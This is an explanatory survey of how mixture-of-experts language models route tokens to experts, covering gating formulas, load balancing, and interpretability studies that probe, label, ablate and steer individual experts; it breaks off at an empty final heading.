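# How mixture-of-experts language models spread computation across experts and layers

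## How a mixture-of-experts model routes a token

A mixture-of-experts language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and runs only a small part of its network for each token. It is a variant of the transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models. A transformer is a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward network transforms each token separately. In an ordinary, or "dense", transformer, every token goes through the same feed-forward network in a given layer. A mixture-of-experts layer has several such networks, called experts, and a router, a small linear map that scores the experts for each token. Only the few experts with the highest scores process that token.

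Routing saves computation because each token uses only some of the model's parameters. Mixtral 8x7B, the open-weight model presented in *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles et al., 2024), has 47 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for each token. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini et al., 2024) compares training a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model with the same number of active parameters, 1.3 billion. The mixture-of-experts model matched the dense model's final performance with about a third of the training tokens, but memory overhead meant that it got there only about twice as fast.

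Training adjusts the routers and the experts together, without anyone assigning each expert a subject. Researchers have to work out afterwards whether and how the experts have specialised.

### One token through one layer

A token enters the expert part of a layer as a hidden state, a vector $u$ of a few thousand numbers (4,096 in Mixtral). It holds what the earlier layers have computed about the token and its context. The router has one weight vector $w_i$ for each of the $N$ experts, and the score of an expert is a dot product. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

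$$r_i = w_i \cdot u, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{r_j}}$$

Top-k routing then keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores. Call this selection $S$. Each expert $E_i$ in $S$ takes the same vector $u$ as input, and the layer adds their weighted outputs to the hidden state:

$$h = u + \sum_{i \in S} g_i \, E_i(u)$$

Here $g_i$ is the gate weight of expert $i$. The formulas follow *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024), which also leaves out a normalisation step that keeps the vectors to a standard scale. The result $h$ goes to the next layer, which has its own router and experts. Expert 5 in one layer has no built-in relation to expert 5 in the next.

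In a small example with four experts and $k = 2$, the hidden state is $u = (1, 2)$ and the router's weight vectors are (2, 0), (−1, 1), (0.5, 0) and (1, −1).

| Expert | Score | Probability over all four | Rescaled over the two selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.609 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.224 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.136 | not run |
| 4 | −1.0 | 0.030 | not run |

Experts 1 and 2 run. If expert 1 outputs (1, 0), expert 2 outputs (0, 2), and the gate weights are the probabilities in the third column, the layer adds (0.609, 0.448) to the token's hidden state, which becomes (1.609, 2.448). Expert 3 contributes nothing, although its probability is more than half that of expert 2. It would replace expert 2 only if its score rose by more than 0.5.

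### Whether the gate weights sum to one

The last column of the table shows a second way to set the gate weights, which is to apply the softmax to the selected scores only. Mixtral's formula does this, as does the one in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The result is the same as dividing each selected probability by the sum of the selected probabilities, so the gate weights always add up to one. With these weights, the layer in the example would add (0.731, 0.538) instead. OLMoE, the model of Muennighoff and colleagues, uses the probabilities over all its experts without rescaling them.

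With rescaling, the router controls only the proportions in which the selected experts contribute. Without it, the router also controls their total weight, which is large when one expert scores far above the rest and small when the scores are nearly equal. It is less clear why a given team chose one or the other. Jiang and colleagues say only that their version is simple and performant, and Muennighoff and colleagues do not list the matter among the key design choices they tested. Both versions work when $k$ is 2 or more, but at $k = 1$ rescaling would fix the gate weight at 1 whatever the score, so the prediction error could no longer train the router through that weight.

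Whether a model rescales the weights of its selected experts matters a good deal for experiments. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, added the same constant to router scores in two models. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which rescales, the selected experts' total weight stayed at one. In OLMoE, which does not, the total rose from about 0.4 to about 0.98, so the intervention changed both which experts ran and how much weight they had in total. Either change could explain a difference between the two models' responses, and Athmaram and colleagues conclude that comparisons across models need to hold the total fixed.

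### Shared experts

Some models add shared experts, which run for every token regardless of the router's scores. Dai and colleagues included them in their design to reduce duplication. Tokens routed to different experts may require some of the same knowledge, which several experts would then each have to store. A shared expert can store this common knowledge once, so the others can specialise. Dai and colleagues' formula adds a shared expert's output to the sum without a gate weight, and their design uses correspondingly fewer routed experts per token to keep the amount of computation constant.

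Later teams have mostly found no benefit from shared experts. Muennighoff and colleagues compared using 4 of 32 routed experts for each token with using 3 of 31 routed experts plus one shared expert, and the version with the shared expert did slightly worse. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that shared experts slowed inference and didn't measurably improve quality. Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a design that dropped the shared experts used in Qwen2.5, but it also changed other things. These results don't rule out a benefit in other designs or at other scales. Anyone interpreting a model with shared experts should account for the computation those experts do in each layer, which doesn't appear in the routing and continues when an experimenter removes a routed expert.

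### Load balancing

Without a countermeasure, routers tend to send nearly all tokens to a few experts. Those experts get the training, improve, and receive still more tokens, while the rest stay useless. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model without any countermeasure and found that all tokens in the first layer initially went to a single expert. A second expert later received some of them, and the others remained largely idle.

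The usual remedy is an extra term in the training loss,

$$L_{\text{balance}} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \, P_i$$

where $f_i$ is the fraction of the tokens in a batch that go to expert $i$ and $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gives it. For $k = 1$ the term equals 1 when the load is perfectly even and approaches $N$ when one expert takes everything. Training lowers it by reducing the probabilities of overloaded experts. Muennighoff and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.01 relative to the main loss.

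Another method replaces the extra loss with a bias on each expert's score, which training adjusts according to how far the expert's load is from an even share. *Function Over Form* (2026), a paper on keeping experts distinct, describes this method as one of its baselines. The Mellum2 team found in short runs that it matched or slightly improved on the loss for expert utilisation, but kept the loss because existing inference software already supported that layout.

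Balancing affects how much specialisation an observer can find. If the loss requires an even load within each small batch, and a small batch contains only computer code, then the code has to spread over all the experts. *Demons in the Detail* (2025) compares this with balancing over the global batch, where code can concentrate on some experts as long as other text fills the rest. Under the global version, experts specialised more by domain, and many of them each received over 20% of the tokens in a set of mathematics examples. Qwen3 uses the global version. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the balancing loss is one reason why earlier studies found so little specialisation. An even spread of tokens may therefore reflect the training objective more than what the experts do.

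### Expert sets, expert paths and the models that recur

The $k$ experts selected for one token at one layer form its expert set. The number of possible sets is the binomial coefficient $\binom{N}{k}$, which is 28 for Mixtral's 2 of 8 experts and 35,960 for gpt-oss-20b's 4 of 32. This number grows very fast when a model uses many small experts. Dai and colleagues intended this, arguing that more combinations allow a more precise match between a token and the knowledge it needs.

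| Model | Layers | Routed experts per layer | k | Shared experts | Possible sets per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 32 | 8 | 2 | none | 28 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 64 | 8 | none | 4,426,165,368 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 24 | 60 | 4 | 1 | 487,635 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 27 (the first is dense) | 64 | 6 | 2 | 74,974,368 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | none | about 1.4 trillion |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24 | 32 | 4 | none | 35,960 |

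The layer and expert counts for Mixtral, Qwen3 and gpt-oss come from their developers. *From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) gives the counts for the other three models. This report also refers repeatedly to two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma4-26B-A4B. In a name like Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, "35B" means about 35 billion parameters in total, and "A3B" means about 3 billion are active for each token.

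Looking at one expert at a time loses much of the information in the full set of experts that ran. In gpt-oss-20b, knowing that a particular expert ran for a token still leaves 4,495 possible sets. Single-expert usage can even fail to distinguish two topics that never share a set. For example, a layer with four experts could use experts 1 and 2 for half of the tokens on one topic and experts 3 and 4 for the other half. On a second topic, it could use experts 1 and 3 for half of the tokens and experts 2 and 4 for the rest. Each expert would then run for half of the tokens on either topic. Whether trained models do anything like this is an empirical question, since a large number of possible sets does not show that a model uses the differences between them.

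Athmaram and colleagues define a token's expert path as the sequence of expert sets it passes through across the layers. But when they build paths for their experiments, they record only the top-scoring expert at each layer, as many studies do. For gpt-oss-20b, this simplification would reduce the number of possibilities per layer from 35,960 to 32.

### Observing routing and intervening on it

Most early work on routing was observational. Researchers ran text through the model, logged which experts ran, and looked for patterns. Such a log can show that an expert runs often on legal text, but not that the model needs it for legal text, since other experts might do the same work if it were removed, or its output might make no difference to the prediction. Engmann and colleagues relate this to Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal claims, in which evidence of association is not enough by itself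 to establish what an intervention would do. They also tested whether usage statistics predict which experts matter for individual tokens, and found none that did so reliably.

Ablation removes or silences a component and measures what changes. Engmann and colleagues replace the output of one selected expert with zero at one token and record the change in the loss, the negative log-probability the model gives to the actual next token. This measures what the expert adds to its set. In the worked example, zeroing expert 1 would leave the hidden state at (1, 2.448). An experimenter could instead bar expert 1 before selection, so that expert 3 would replace it, to test how well the model does with a substitute.

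Steering means changing an internal quantity and measuring how the output changes. Athmaram and colleagues add a constant to a target expert's router score and then run top-$k$ selection as usual, so the target joins the set and the router still chooses the other $k - 1$ experts. The experts at that layer get the same input as before, whereas changing the hidden state would change their input. The drawback is that adding the constant also raises the target's gate weight. In the example, adding 1 to expert 3's score brings it into the set with a rescaled weight of 0.38. Adding 8 gives it a weight above 0.99, so expert 1 still runs but contributes almost nothing.

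### Mixtral's search for topic experts

What experts do became a pressing question with Mixtral, a strong model whose public weights anyone could examine. Jiang and colleagues were the first to look, measuring how often each expert ran at the first layer, a middle layer and the last layer on text from several parts of The Pile, a large public collection. They saw no obvious pattern, though they had expected that some experts might have specialised in subjects such as mathematics or biology. The distribution over experts was very similar for physics and mathematics papers written in LaTeX, biology abstracts and philosophy papers.

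Only a set of synthetic mathematics problems was routed differently, and the difference was slight. Jiang and colleagues attributed it to the set's artificial and narrow language. The patterns they noticed seemed to follow syntax more. The word "self" in Python code often went through the same expert, as did "Question" in English, and the indentation in code always went to the same experts. In the later layers, neighbouring tokens also shared experts more often than chance would predict.

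The result may be partly peculiar to Mixtral. Muennighoff and colleagues ran a similar analysis and also found that Mixtral used its experts nearly uniformly, but their own model, OLMoE, showed clear specialisation. One expert in its first layer ran for almost every token of scientific text from arXiv. They hypothesise that the difference arises because Mixtral's developers reportedly started from a dense model and copied its feed-forward network into every expert, so all eight began identical and had less room to diverge. They did not test this on Mixtral.

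Jiang and colleagues tallied each expert separately, one layer at a time. Two topics could match in all of those tallies and still differ in which pairs of experts ran together, or in which middle-layer experts followed which first-layer experts. The analysis therefore left open whether Mixtral's routing is unrelated to topic, or whether topic shows up in groups of experts, in paths across layers, or in the hidden state from which the router computes its scores.

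## The view that single experts can be interpreted

Jiang and colleagues found no topic experts in Mixtral, but other researchers still hold that each expert has an identifiable function. Their argument starts from dense models, which are hard to interpret because the neurons of a feed-forward network (the individual numbers in its intermediate vector) are usually polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. The common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts must share neurons. To separate them, researchers train an extra network, a sparse autoencoder, on a layer's activations. Covering a whole model requires training one for every layer.

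A mixture-of-experts model is already divided into experts, each of which processes only the tokens that a router sends it. OLMoE has 1,024 experts, few enough to examine one at a time. If every expert did one describable job, an auditor could read a routing log as a list of operations, and a developer could change a behaviour by editing a few experts. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) makes the fullest case that single experts can be interpreted.

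The view contains three claims that need different evidence. The first is that an expert can be described, which requires a short label that predicts when the expert is active or what it contributes. The second is that the expert is sufficient, which requires the layer to do about as well with that expert alone. The third is that the expert is necessary, which requires showing that the output gets worse when the expert is removed or weakened. One claim can hold without the others. For example, if two experts do the same job, both are easy to describe, but the model may do as well without either one as long as it keeps the other.

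### Probing for neurons with one meaning

Herbst and colleagues begin below the level of the expert, with its neurons. They use k-sparse probing, a method they take from Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. The $k$ here counts neurons, not selected experts. The method tests how few neurons it takes to detect a concept:

1. Choose a yes-or-no concept, such as whether a token is part of a LaTeX superscript, and collect tokens of both kinds. Herbst and colleagues collect 5,000, half of them positive.
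2. Record the activation $h_j$ of every neuron $j$ in one component, which is either a dense feed-forward network or a single expert. For an expert, keep only the tokens that the router sent to it.
3. For each neuron, compute the gap between its average activation on positive tokens ($y = 1$) and on negative ones ($y = 0$), and keep the $k$ neurons with the largest gaps:

$$a_j = \left|\, \mathbb{E}[h_j \mid y = 1] - \mathbb{E}[h_j \mid y = 0] \,\right|$$

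4. Train a simple classifier (logistic regression) on those $k$ neurons with three quarters of the tokens, and test it on the rest. The result is an F1 score, which combines precision (how many of the tokens it flags are right) and recall (how many of the right tokens it flags) and is 1 at best.

Suppose one neuron's activation averages 2.0 on superscripts and 0.1 elsewhere, and no other neuron has a gap above 0.5. At $k = 1$, the classifier uses only that neuron. If the classifier does well, the neuron is close to monosemantic for superscripts. If the classifier needs 16 or 32 neurons to do well, the concept is spread across many neurons.

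Herbst and colleagues ran this test on 58 concepts (parts of speech, LaTeX, code and general text features) in six dense models and six mixture-of-experts models. For each concept, they report results from the best-scoring layer and, in the mixture-of-experts models, the best-scoring expert. Experts beat dense networks in every category. The gap was widest at $k = 1$, where experts often scored near the maximum and dense networks scored poorly. OLMoE, which uses 1 billion parameters per token, also beat the dense OLMo-7B, which uses all of its 7 billion, so a larger total size does not explain the difference.

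Neurons were easier to interpret in models that route each token to a smaller share of their experts. Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts for each token, scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6%. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) had already found the same trend in toy models.

However, reporting only the best component biases this comparison toward the model with more components. OLMoE has 1,024 experts and OLMo-7B has 32 layers, so OLMoE's best score would tend to be higher even if its typical neuron were no cleaner. The trend with sparsity has the same problem, since Mixtral has 256 experts and Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144. The filter in step 2 can also inflate an expert's score, because Herbst and colleagues balance positive and negative tokens before filtering. If nine in ten of the tokens that reach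 an expert are superscripts, a classifier that always predicts "superscript" gets an F1 of about 0.95. They acknowledge that the router has already done some coarse sorting, and they mean to measure the representation inside the expert. But this sorting makes it hard to say how much of the advantage comes from the neurons and how much from the routing.

### Labels for whole experts

If each neuron in an expert has one meaning, and the router sends that expert only related tokens, the expert as a whole should do something coherent. Herbst and colleagues call this modular monosemanticity and test it by having a language model write a label for each expert.

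The study measures how active an expert is by the length of the vector it adds to the hidden state, $g_i \lVert E_i(u) \rVert_2$. The gate weight alone is not enough, because an expert can get a high weight and still output almost nothing. For each expert, the study collects the 40 snippets in which this length peaks highest, from 2 million tokens of text. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a Google model, reads 20 of the snippets, along with the tokens whose probability the expert's output raises most, and writes a one-sentence description. In a separate run, the same model gets the description with ten of the remaining snippets and ten that belong to other experts in the same layer, and judges which ones fit.

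Herbst and colleagues labelled every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and in three layers each of Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, a Baidu model. Most F1 scores were above 0.8, and in Qwen3 they were often above 0.9. This is good evidence that a short label can describe when an expert responds most strongly, but weaker evidence about what the expert does the rest of the time. An OLMoE expert processes one token in eight on average, or about 250,000 of the 2 million, while both the label and its test rely on the 40 snippets with the strongest responses.

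In one failure that Herbst and colleagues analyse, an OLMoE expert was labelled as predicting the second half of common abbreviations because 11 of its 20 snippets contained "i.e.". The expert also completed "jungle" from "j" and continued file paths and web addresses, and the label's F1 was 0.46. A label can also be wrong when its score is high. An expert in OLMoE's layer 9 scored 0.88 as a detector of names and places from non-Western cultures, but on closer inspection Herbst and colleagues concluded that it responds to letter patterns such as "iy" and "awa", which are common in such names. One of its strongest examples came from the name of a financial website, GuruFocus.

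### The expert that closes LaTeX brackets

Researchers have disagreed about whether experts specialise in broad domains, as Muennighoff and colleagues found in OLMoE, or in surface features such as particular tokens, as Jiang and colleagues suspected in Mixtral. Herbst and colleagues instead think that an expert performs one specific operation, though it may do so only within a particular domain.

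A clear example is expert 17 in OLMoE's last layer. It runs inside LaTeX formulas, especially on indexed variables and single letters, and raises the probability of closing braces. Its label, which says that it closes LaTeX mathematical environments, had a perfect F1 score of 1.0. An expert one layer earlier runs mostly on ordinary connecting words such as "and" and "of" but raises the probability of role-playing game vocabulary, including "raid", "spell" and "DR" (damage reduction).

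To measure this without labels, Herbst and colleagues group the model's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters of similar tokens. They then compare each expert's distribution over the clusters with the average for its layer, once for the tokens the expert receives and once for the tokens it promotes. Each comparison gives a score from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The bracket-closing expert receives all sorts of tokens, so its score for received tokens stays low, at 0.065 even with 5,000 clusters. It promotes a very narrow set, so its score for promoted tokens rises from 0.049 with 10 clusters to 0.349 with 5,000.

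They found the same rise across OLMoE's late layers and take it as evidence that experts perform narrow operations rather than cover broad domains. But part of the rise is arithmetic, because splitting clusters into smaller ones can never lower this kind of divergence. Finer clusters would therefore tend to give higher scores under either account. The gap between the bracket expert's scores for what it receives and what it promotes is more convincing evidence, because both scores use the same clusters.

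In a last test, Herbst and colleagues checked whether a label predicts an expert's effect on the output. Gemini used the labels of 30 OLMoE experts to write new sentences, each with a trigger word, where the expert should run, and a target word, which the expert should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the second "the" is the trigger and "room" is the target. The researchers then ranked the layer's experts by direct logit attribution, which estimates how much each expert's output raises the target's score. In most cases the labelled expert came first or among the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, the router did not select the labelled expert at all in 80% of cases.

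Ranking first is a strong result, but ranking in the top eight is much weaker evidence because OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer, so any expert that runs and raises the target's score at all will be among them. Herbst and colleagues call the test causal, but it adds up what an expert contributes directly and never removes the expert. It therefore supports the claim that experts can be described by their effects as well as their inputs, but doesn't show whether the model needs them. The researchers do not claim that experts are entirely monosemantic. They allow that concepts may be superposed across experts, and they recommend treating labels as tentative until ablations confirm them. Memory limits also kept them from testing the largest models.

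### Whether one expert is enough

*MoE Lens* (Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues, 2025) mainly studies DeepSeekMoE, which has two shared experts and runs 6 of 64 routed experts at each layer. It reports that the top-weighted expert alone comes close to the output of all six.

Their main tool is early decoding. A language model normally turns its final hidden state into next-token scores by normalising it and multiplying it by an output matrix. The logit lens applies this last step to a hidden state from an earlier layer, which gives a rough picture of what the model would predict if it stopped there. *MoE Lens* adapts the method to single experts by decoding the hidden state $u$ that enters the expert part of the layer plus the output of the top-weighted expert. The comparison is with the same hidden state plus all six experts:

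$$H_1 = u + g_1 E_1(u), \qquad H_6 = u + \sum_{i=1}^{6} g_i E_i(u)$$

The two versions decoded to nearly the same predictions. The cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was high at every layer and reached 0.95 at some.

$H_1$ and $H_6$ both contain $u$, so they can be similar even when the top expert contributes little of what the six experts add together. For example, suppose $u = (10, 0, 0)$, the top expert adds $(0, 1, 0)$, and the other five together add $(0, 0, 2)$. The other five contribute twice as much as the top expert, in an orthogonal direction, yet the cosine similarity between $H_1$ and $H_6$ is 0.98. The similarity between $u$ alone and $H_6$ is already 0.976. A high similarity may therefore show only that one layer changes the hidden state very little. Crediting the top expert would require knowing how much closer $H_1$ is to $H_6$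 than $u$ is.

The perplexity test is better evidence. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, and it rose by only 5% when Chaudhari and colleagues used one routed expert instead of six. So the top expert seems nearly enough for average next-token prediction in this model. But the top expert changes from token to token, so this doesn't mean that one particular expert could handle a domain. DeepSeekMoE also used its two shared experts alongside the routed one. Chaudhari and colleagues ask for tests on more architectures and with a more robust decoding method.

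### Steering and suppressing experts in small models

Finding out whether an expert is needed requires intervening on it. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) do this in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, using models they built to make experts easy to interpret. The models have 76 to 84 million parameters and 8 layers, each with 1,024 tiny experts. Every expert is "rank-1", meaning it measures the hidden state along a single direction and adds a multiple of one fixed output vector.

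The routers are also nonstandard. Each expert has a learned position, its centroid, in a 64-dimensional space. The router projects each token into that space and selects the experts whose centroids have the highest cosine similarity to the projected token. Routing therefore depends only on direction, and researchers can inspect which experts lie close together.

Because an expert's output vector is fixed, multiplying it by the output matrix shows which words the expert promotes. One expert promotes "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier", and another promotes London, Paris, Berlin and Rome. Ternovtsii and Bilak call their experts monosemantic by construction, but an expert that can write only one vector can still promote a mixture of words. They judged about 15% of the 8,192 experts to be clear specialists and 65% to be moderately polysemantic. The rest mostly absorb very common tokens or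 turn one kind of word into another.

They then intervened in three ways:

- To steer, they moved the token's routing position towards an expert's centroid. With the expert for words about time, the probability of such words rose by a median of 321% over 44 prompts, and it rose on 98% of them. With a geographic expert the median was 56% over 39 prompts.
- To suppress an expert, they barred the router from selecting it. Blocking the time expert cut the probability of time words by 33.7%, and blocking the geographic expert cut that of place words by 23.2%. Blocking the chosen experts for numbers and for discourse words such as "moreover" changed almost nothing, because the router rarely selected them on the test prompts.
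- To knock an expert out, they set its weights to zero. After "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", removing one expert in layer 6 lowered the probability of "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%.

Suppression and knockout experiments support the claim that some experts are needed, at least for particular words in particular contexts. As a control, Ternovtsii and Bilak blocked random experts, which had no effect. This control is weak because a random expert in a layer of 1,024 would almost never have run anyway. Blocking a different expert that did run would be a fairer test of whether the labelled expert is special.

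Ternovtsii and Bilak also steered two experts at once. When they targeted the time expert in layer 4 and a number expert in layer 7, the effects were nearly additive. The time effect fell only from 567% alone to 513% in combination, and the number effect from 19% to 18%. Two targets in the same layer interfered badly. When they steered the time and geographic experts of layer 4 together, the time effect fell from 567% to 41%. They attribute this interference to the method, since moving the token towards one centroid changes its similarity to every expert in that layer.

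The reported figures cover only one pair of experts in different layers, one of them with a small effect, and they concern steering, not removal. This is too little evidence to show that effects across layers generally add up. If they did, researchers could study experts one at a time and sum the results, which would greatly help the single-expert view. Ternovtsii and Bilak show that steering works with ordinary linear routers as well as with cosine routing. They make no claim about billion-parameter models, more varied training text or full-sized experts, which they expect could be more polysemantic.

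### Domain experts and driver experts

Two other studies work with full-sized models and ask whether changing the weight of selected experts changes accuracy.

Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, look for experts that a domain uses often and that handle its most informative tokens. They first estimate from gradients how strongly each token in a set of questions affects the model's loss, and mark the top 15 to 50% as domain-specific. Each expert $e$ then gets a score for domain $D$:

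$$g(e) = P(e \mid D)\,\bigl[P(\text{specific} \mid e) - P(\text{common} \mid e)\bigr]$$

The first factor is how often the expert runs on the domain. The term in brackets is the share of the expert's tokens that are domain-specific minus the share that are common. An expert that runs often but mostly on common tokens therefore scores low.

Do and colleagues then multiply the router weights of the top-scoring experts by a constant. Tripling the weight of one expert improved accuracy on a sample of university-level mathematics questions by 3% to 45% in all ten models they tried. With their rule of thumb of boosting about 1% of experts, average accuracy over four subjects rose from 81.7% to 83.3% in one version of Qwen3-30B and from 69.8% to 84.4% in gpt-oss-120b.

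The largest gains may have little to do with domain experts. In chemistry, gpt-oss-120b went from 50.2% to 79.2%, but a rival steering method brought it to 78.0% and light fine-tuning to 79.8%. Three different methods each gained 28 to 30 points, so something was probably holding the original score down. In biology, the same model also started below the much smaller gpt-oss-20b.

Do and colleagues also got mixed results when they varied the experiment. In gpt-oss-20b, which has 768 experts, amplifying 5 or 10 of them lowered biology accuracy from 76.4% to about 73%, while amplifying 20 raised it to 78.7%. Multiplying the weights of those 20 by 0.1, which should weaken them, also raised accuracy slightly, to 77.0%. The study therefore gives some evidence that a domain label picks out useful experts, but no evidence that the model needs them. The main experiments also lack a control that amplifies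 random experts. Do and colleagues acknowledge as limitations that they used medium-sized datasets and tested no models above 120 billion parameters.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, distinguish domain experts, which run often on a domain and with a confident gate weight, from driver experts, which sway the output. They score domain experts by $(1 - H) \cdot A$, where $A$ is how often the expert runs and $H$ is an entropy term that measures uncertainty in its gate weight. They identify driver experts as those for which a fixed-size disturbance of the router scores changes the model's prediction most. They then multiply the scores of each type of expert by a factor such as 1.2 or 0.8. The table gives accuracy in per cent for two of their three models, on recognising emotions in dialogue and on school mathematics.

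| Change to router scores | DeepSeek-MoE, emotions | DeepSeek-MoE, maths | Qwen1.5-MoE, emotions | Qwen1.5-MoE, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 84.6 | 61.3 | 81.2 |
| Domain experts raised | 62.4 | 86.8 | 62.5 | 81.6 |
| Domain experts lowered | 55.3 | 81.3 | 54.2 | 80.4 |
| Driver experts raised | 64.4 | 86.8 | 64.3 | 81.6 |
| Driver experts lowered | 51.5 | 75.8 | 50.3 | 75.0 |

Lowering either type of expert reduced accuracy, and lowering driver experts reduced it more. Some of that difference arises because Hu and colleagues chose driver experts for their influence on the output. Of the studies on full-sized models, this one comes closest to showing that selected experts are needed, but its figures need some caution. In mathematics, the results for raising domain experts and raising driver experts are identical to four decimal places in all three models, so they can't show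 which type helps more. For Mixtral on emotions, the paper's text and table disagree about which result belongs to which type of lowered expert.

Hu and colleagues note that their selection depends on thresholds and that three models may not represent other designs. Their main tables don't include a test that applies the same change to an equal number of ordinary experts. Because they adjust a whole set of experts at once, the drop in accuracy doesn't show how much each one contributed.

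## The view that experts have mixed roles and work in groups

Herbst and colleagues' labels rest on the assumptions that an expert has one role and that a researcher can identify this role without looking at the experts that run alongside it. Some researchers reject the first assumption and argue that a typical expert serves several unrelated purposes. Others reject the second and argue that experts matter as members of a set, which would make the set a better unit of analysis. Either objection could hold without the other, because an expert could serve several purposes on its own or serve a single purpose that depends on other experts.

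### Why unrelated features might share an expert

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue in *RouterInterp* that several "micro-domains" have to share an expert, because text contains far more of these fine-grained categories, such as disease names, C++ preprocessor commands or kitchen spices, than a layer has experts. They contrast two hypotheses about which micro-domains share an expert. Under the domain specialisation hypothesis, related micro-domains go together, so one expert might handle anatomy, diseases and medical procedures. Under the superposed specialisation hypothesis, which they favour and which is named after superposition in neurons, an expert handles a collection of unrelated micro-domains.

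They give two reasons to expect unrelated collections. First, two features that are rarely active together can share an expert's weights with little interference, while two closely related features would often be active for the same token and interfere with each other. Second, load balancing spreads each subject over all the experts if the load has to be even within small batches. It is unclear whether the second argument applies to the two models in the study, because OLMoE's developers trained with batches of 4 million tokens and OpenAI hasn't published the figure for gpt-oss.

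### How RouterInterp describes an expert

RouterInterp describes what makes the router select an expert, in terms of features from a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder has an encoder, which turns a hidden state $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder, which rebuilds the hidden state from the few that remain:

$$x \approx b + \sum_f z_f \, d_f$$

Here $z_f$ is the activation of feature $f$, $d_f$ is the direction it adds, and $b$ is a constant. Training minimises the reconstruction error. Because only a few features may be active for each token, each feature tends to represent one recognisable thing. The autoencoders for gpt-oss-20b have 131,072 features, with 64 or 128 active for a typical token. Autoencoders suit this task because the router is linear, so anything that affects its scores must be represented linearly in the hidden state.

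The method then works in four steps:

1. For each token, compute the expert's margin $m_i = r_i - \tau_i$, where $r_i$ is its router score and $\tau_i$ is the $k$-th highest score among the other experts. The expert runs if the margin is positive. In the earlier example with four experts, expert 2 has a margin of 0.5 and expert 3 a margin of −0.5.
2. Use the gradient to estimate how much each active feature contributes to the margin: $c_{if} = z_f \, d_f \cdot \nabla_x m_i$. If a feature contributes 0.7 to expert 2's margin of 0.5, removing that feature would probably drop expert 2 from the set.
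3. For each feature, average the positive contributions over tokens that go to the expert, and subtract the average over tokens that don't. Assign each feature to at most one expert, and keep the 45 highest-scoring features for each expert.
4. For each of those features, collect passages in which the feature is active and the expert runs, and passages in which the feature is active but the expert does not run. A language model (Claude Sonnet 5) compares the two and writes a single description, merging features that follow the same pattern and keeping unrelated ones apart.

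The description of a randomly chosen expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b covers bruises and other injuries, code and scientific notation, the endings of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes.

### How well the descriptions predict routing

To test a description of an expert, Lasy and colleagues gave it to a second language model along with 100 passages and asked which ones matched. The expert ran on highlighted tokens in 15 of the passages and never ran in the other 85. On gpt-oss-20b, RouterInterp's average F1 score was 0.492, about 65% higher than the 0.299 from looking up the 100 tokens that most often went to each expert. Earlier abstracts of *RouterInterp* put the gain at 77% in the workshop version and 57% in the conference version. On OLMoE, the latest version reports 0.602, against 0.342 for the token lookup.

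About three fifths of the improvement over token lookup doesn't depend on the autoencoder's features. When the language model wrote its description from ordinary passages that activated the expert, without any features, it scored 0.417 on gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.26 for saying yes to every passage. The features mainly make the descriptions more precise, but even with them, more than half of the passages that the second model matched to a description were wrong.

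### How mixed the roles are

A long description could still describe one broad subject. To check, Lasy and colleagues took the 20 most predictive features of each expert, had a language model describe each feature, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. On average, an expert's 20 features fell into 11.3 clusters in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. They read the domain hypothesis as predicting one cluster. Random assignment to equally large clusters would give about 16.6.

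A prediction of one cluster is very strict, since an expert in medicine might well have separate clusters for anatomy, drugs and hospital procedures. Assigning each feature to only one expert could also raise the count, because it splits up related features that several experts share. The result is still hard to reconcile with experts that each cover a single well-defined subject. But 11.3 is about a third below the random figure, so the features are more closely related than a random collection would be.

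Lasy and colleagues also repeated Jiang and colleagues' comparison of sources in The Pile, using gpt-oss-20b and about 10 million tokens. A few experts were strongly skewed towards GitHub or arXiv, but most received tokens from each source roughly in proportion to its share of the text. This is evidence against experts that specialise in broad subjects, but not against experts whose domains cut across the sources, such as one for a grammatical construction.

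An expert that receives mixed inputs may still do specialised work. The OLMoE expert that closes LaTeX brackets receives many kinds of tokens but promotes a narrow set of them, so it would appear mixed in a study of its inputs and specialised in a study of its outputs. RouterInterp describes only what leads the router to select an expert. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group tokens that resemble each other or tokens that need similar processing, and suggest that the second possibility may be more productive to study.

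### The standing committee

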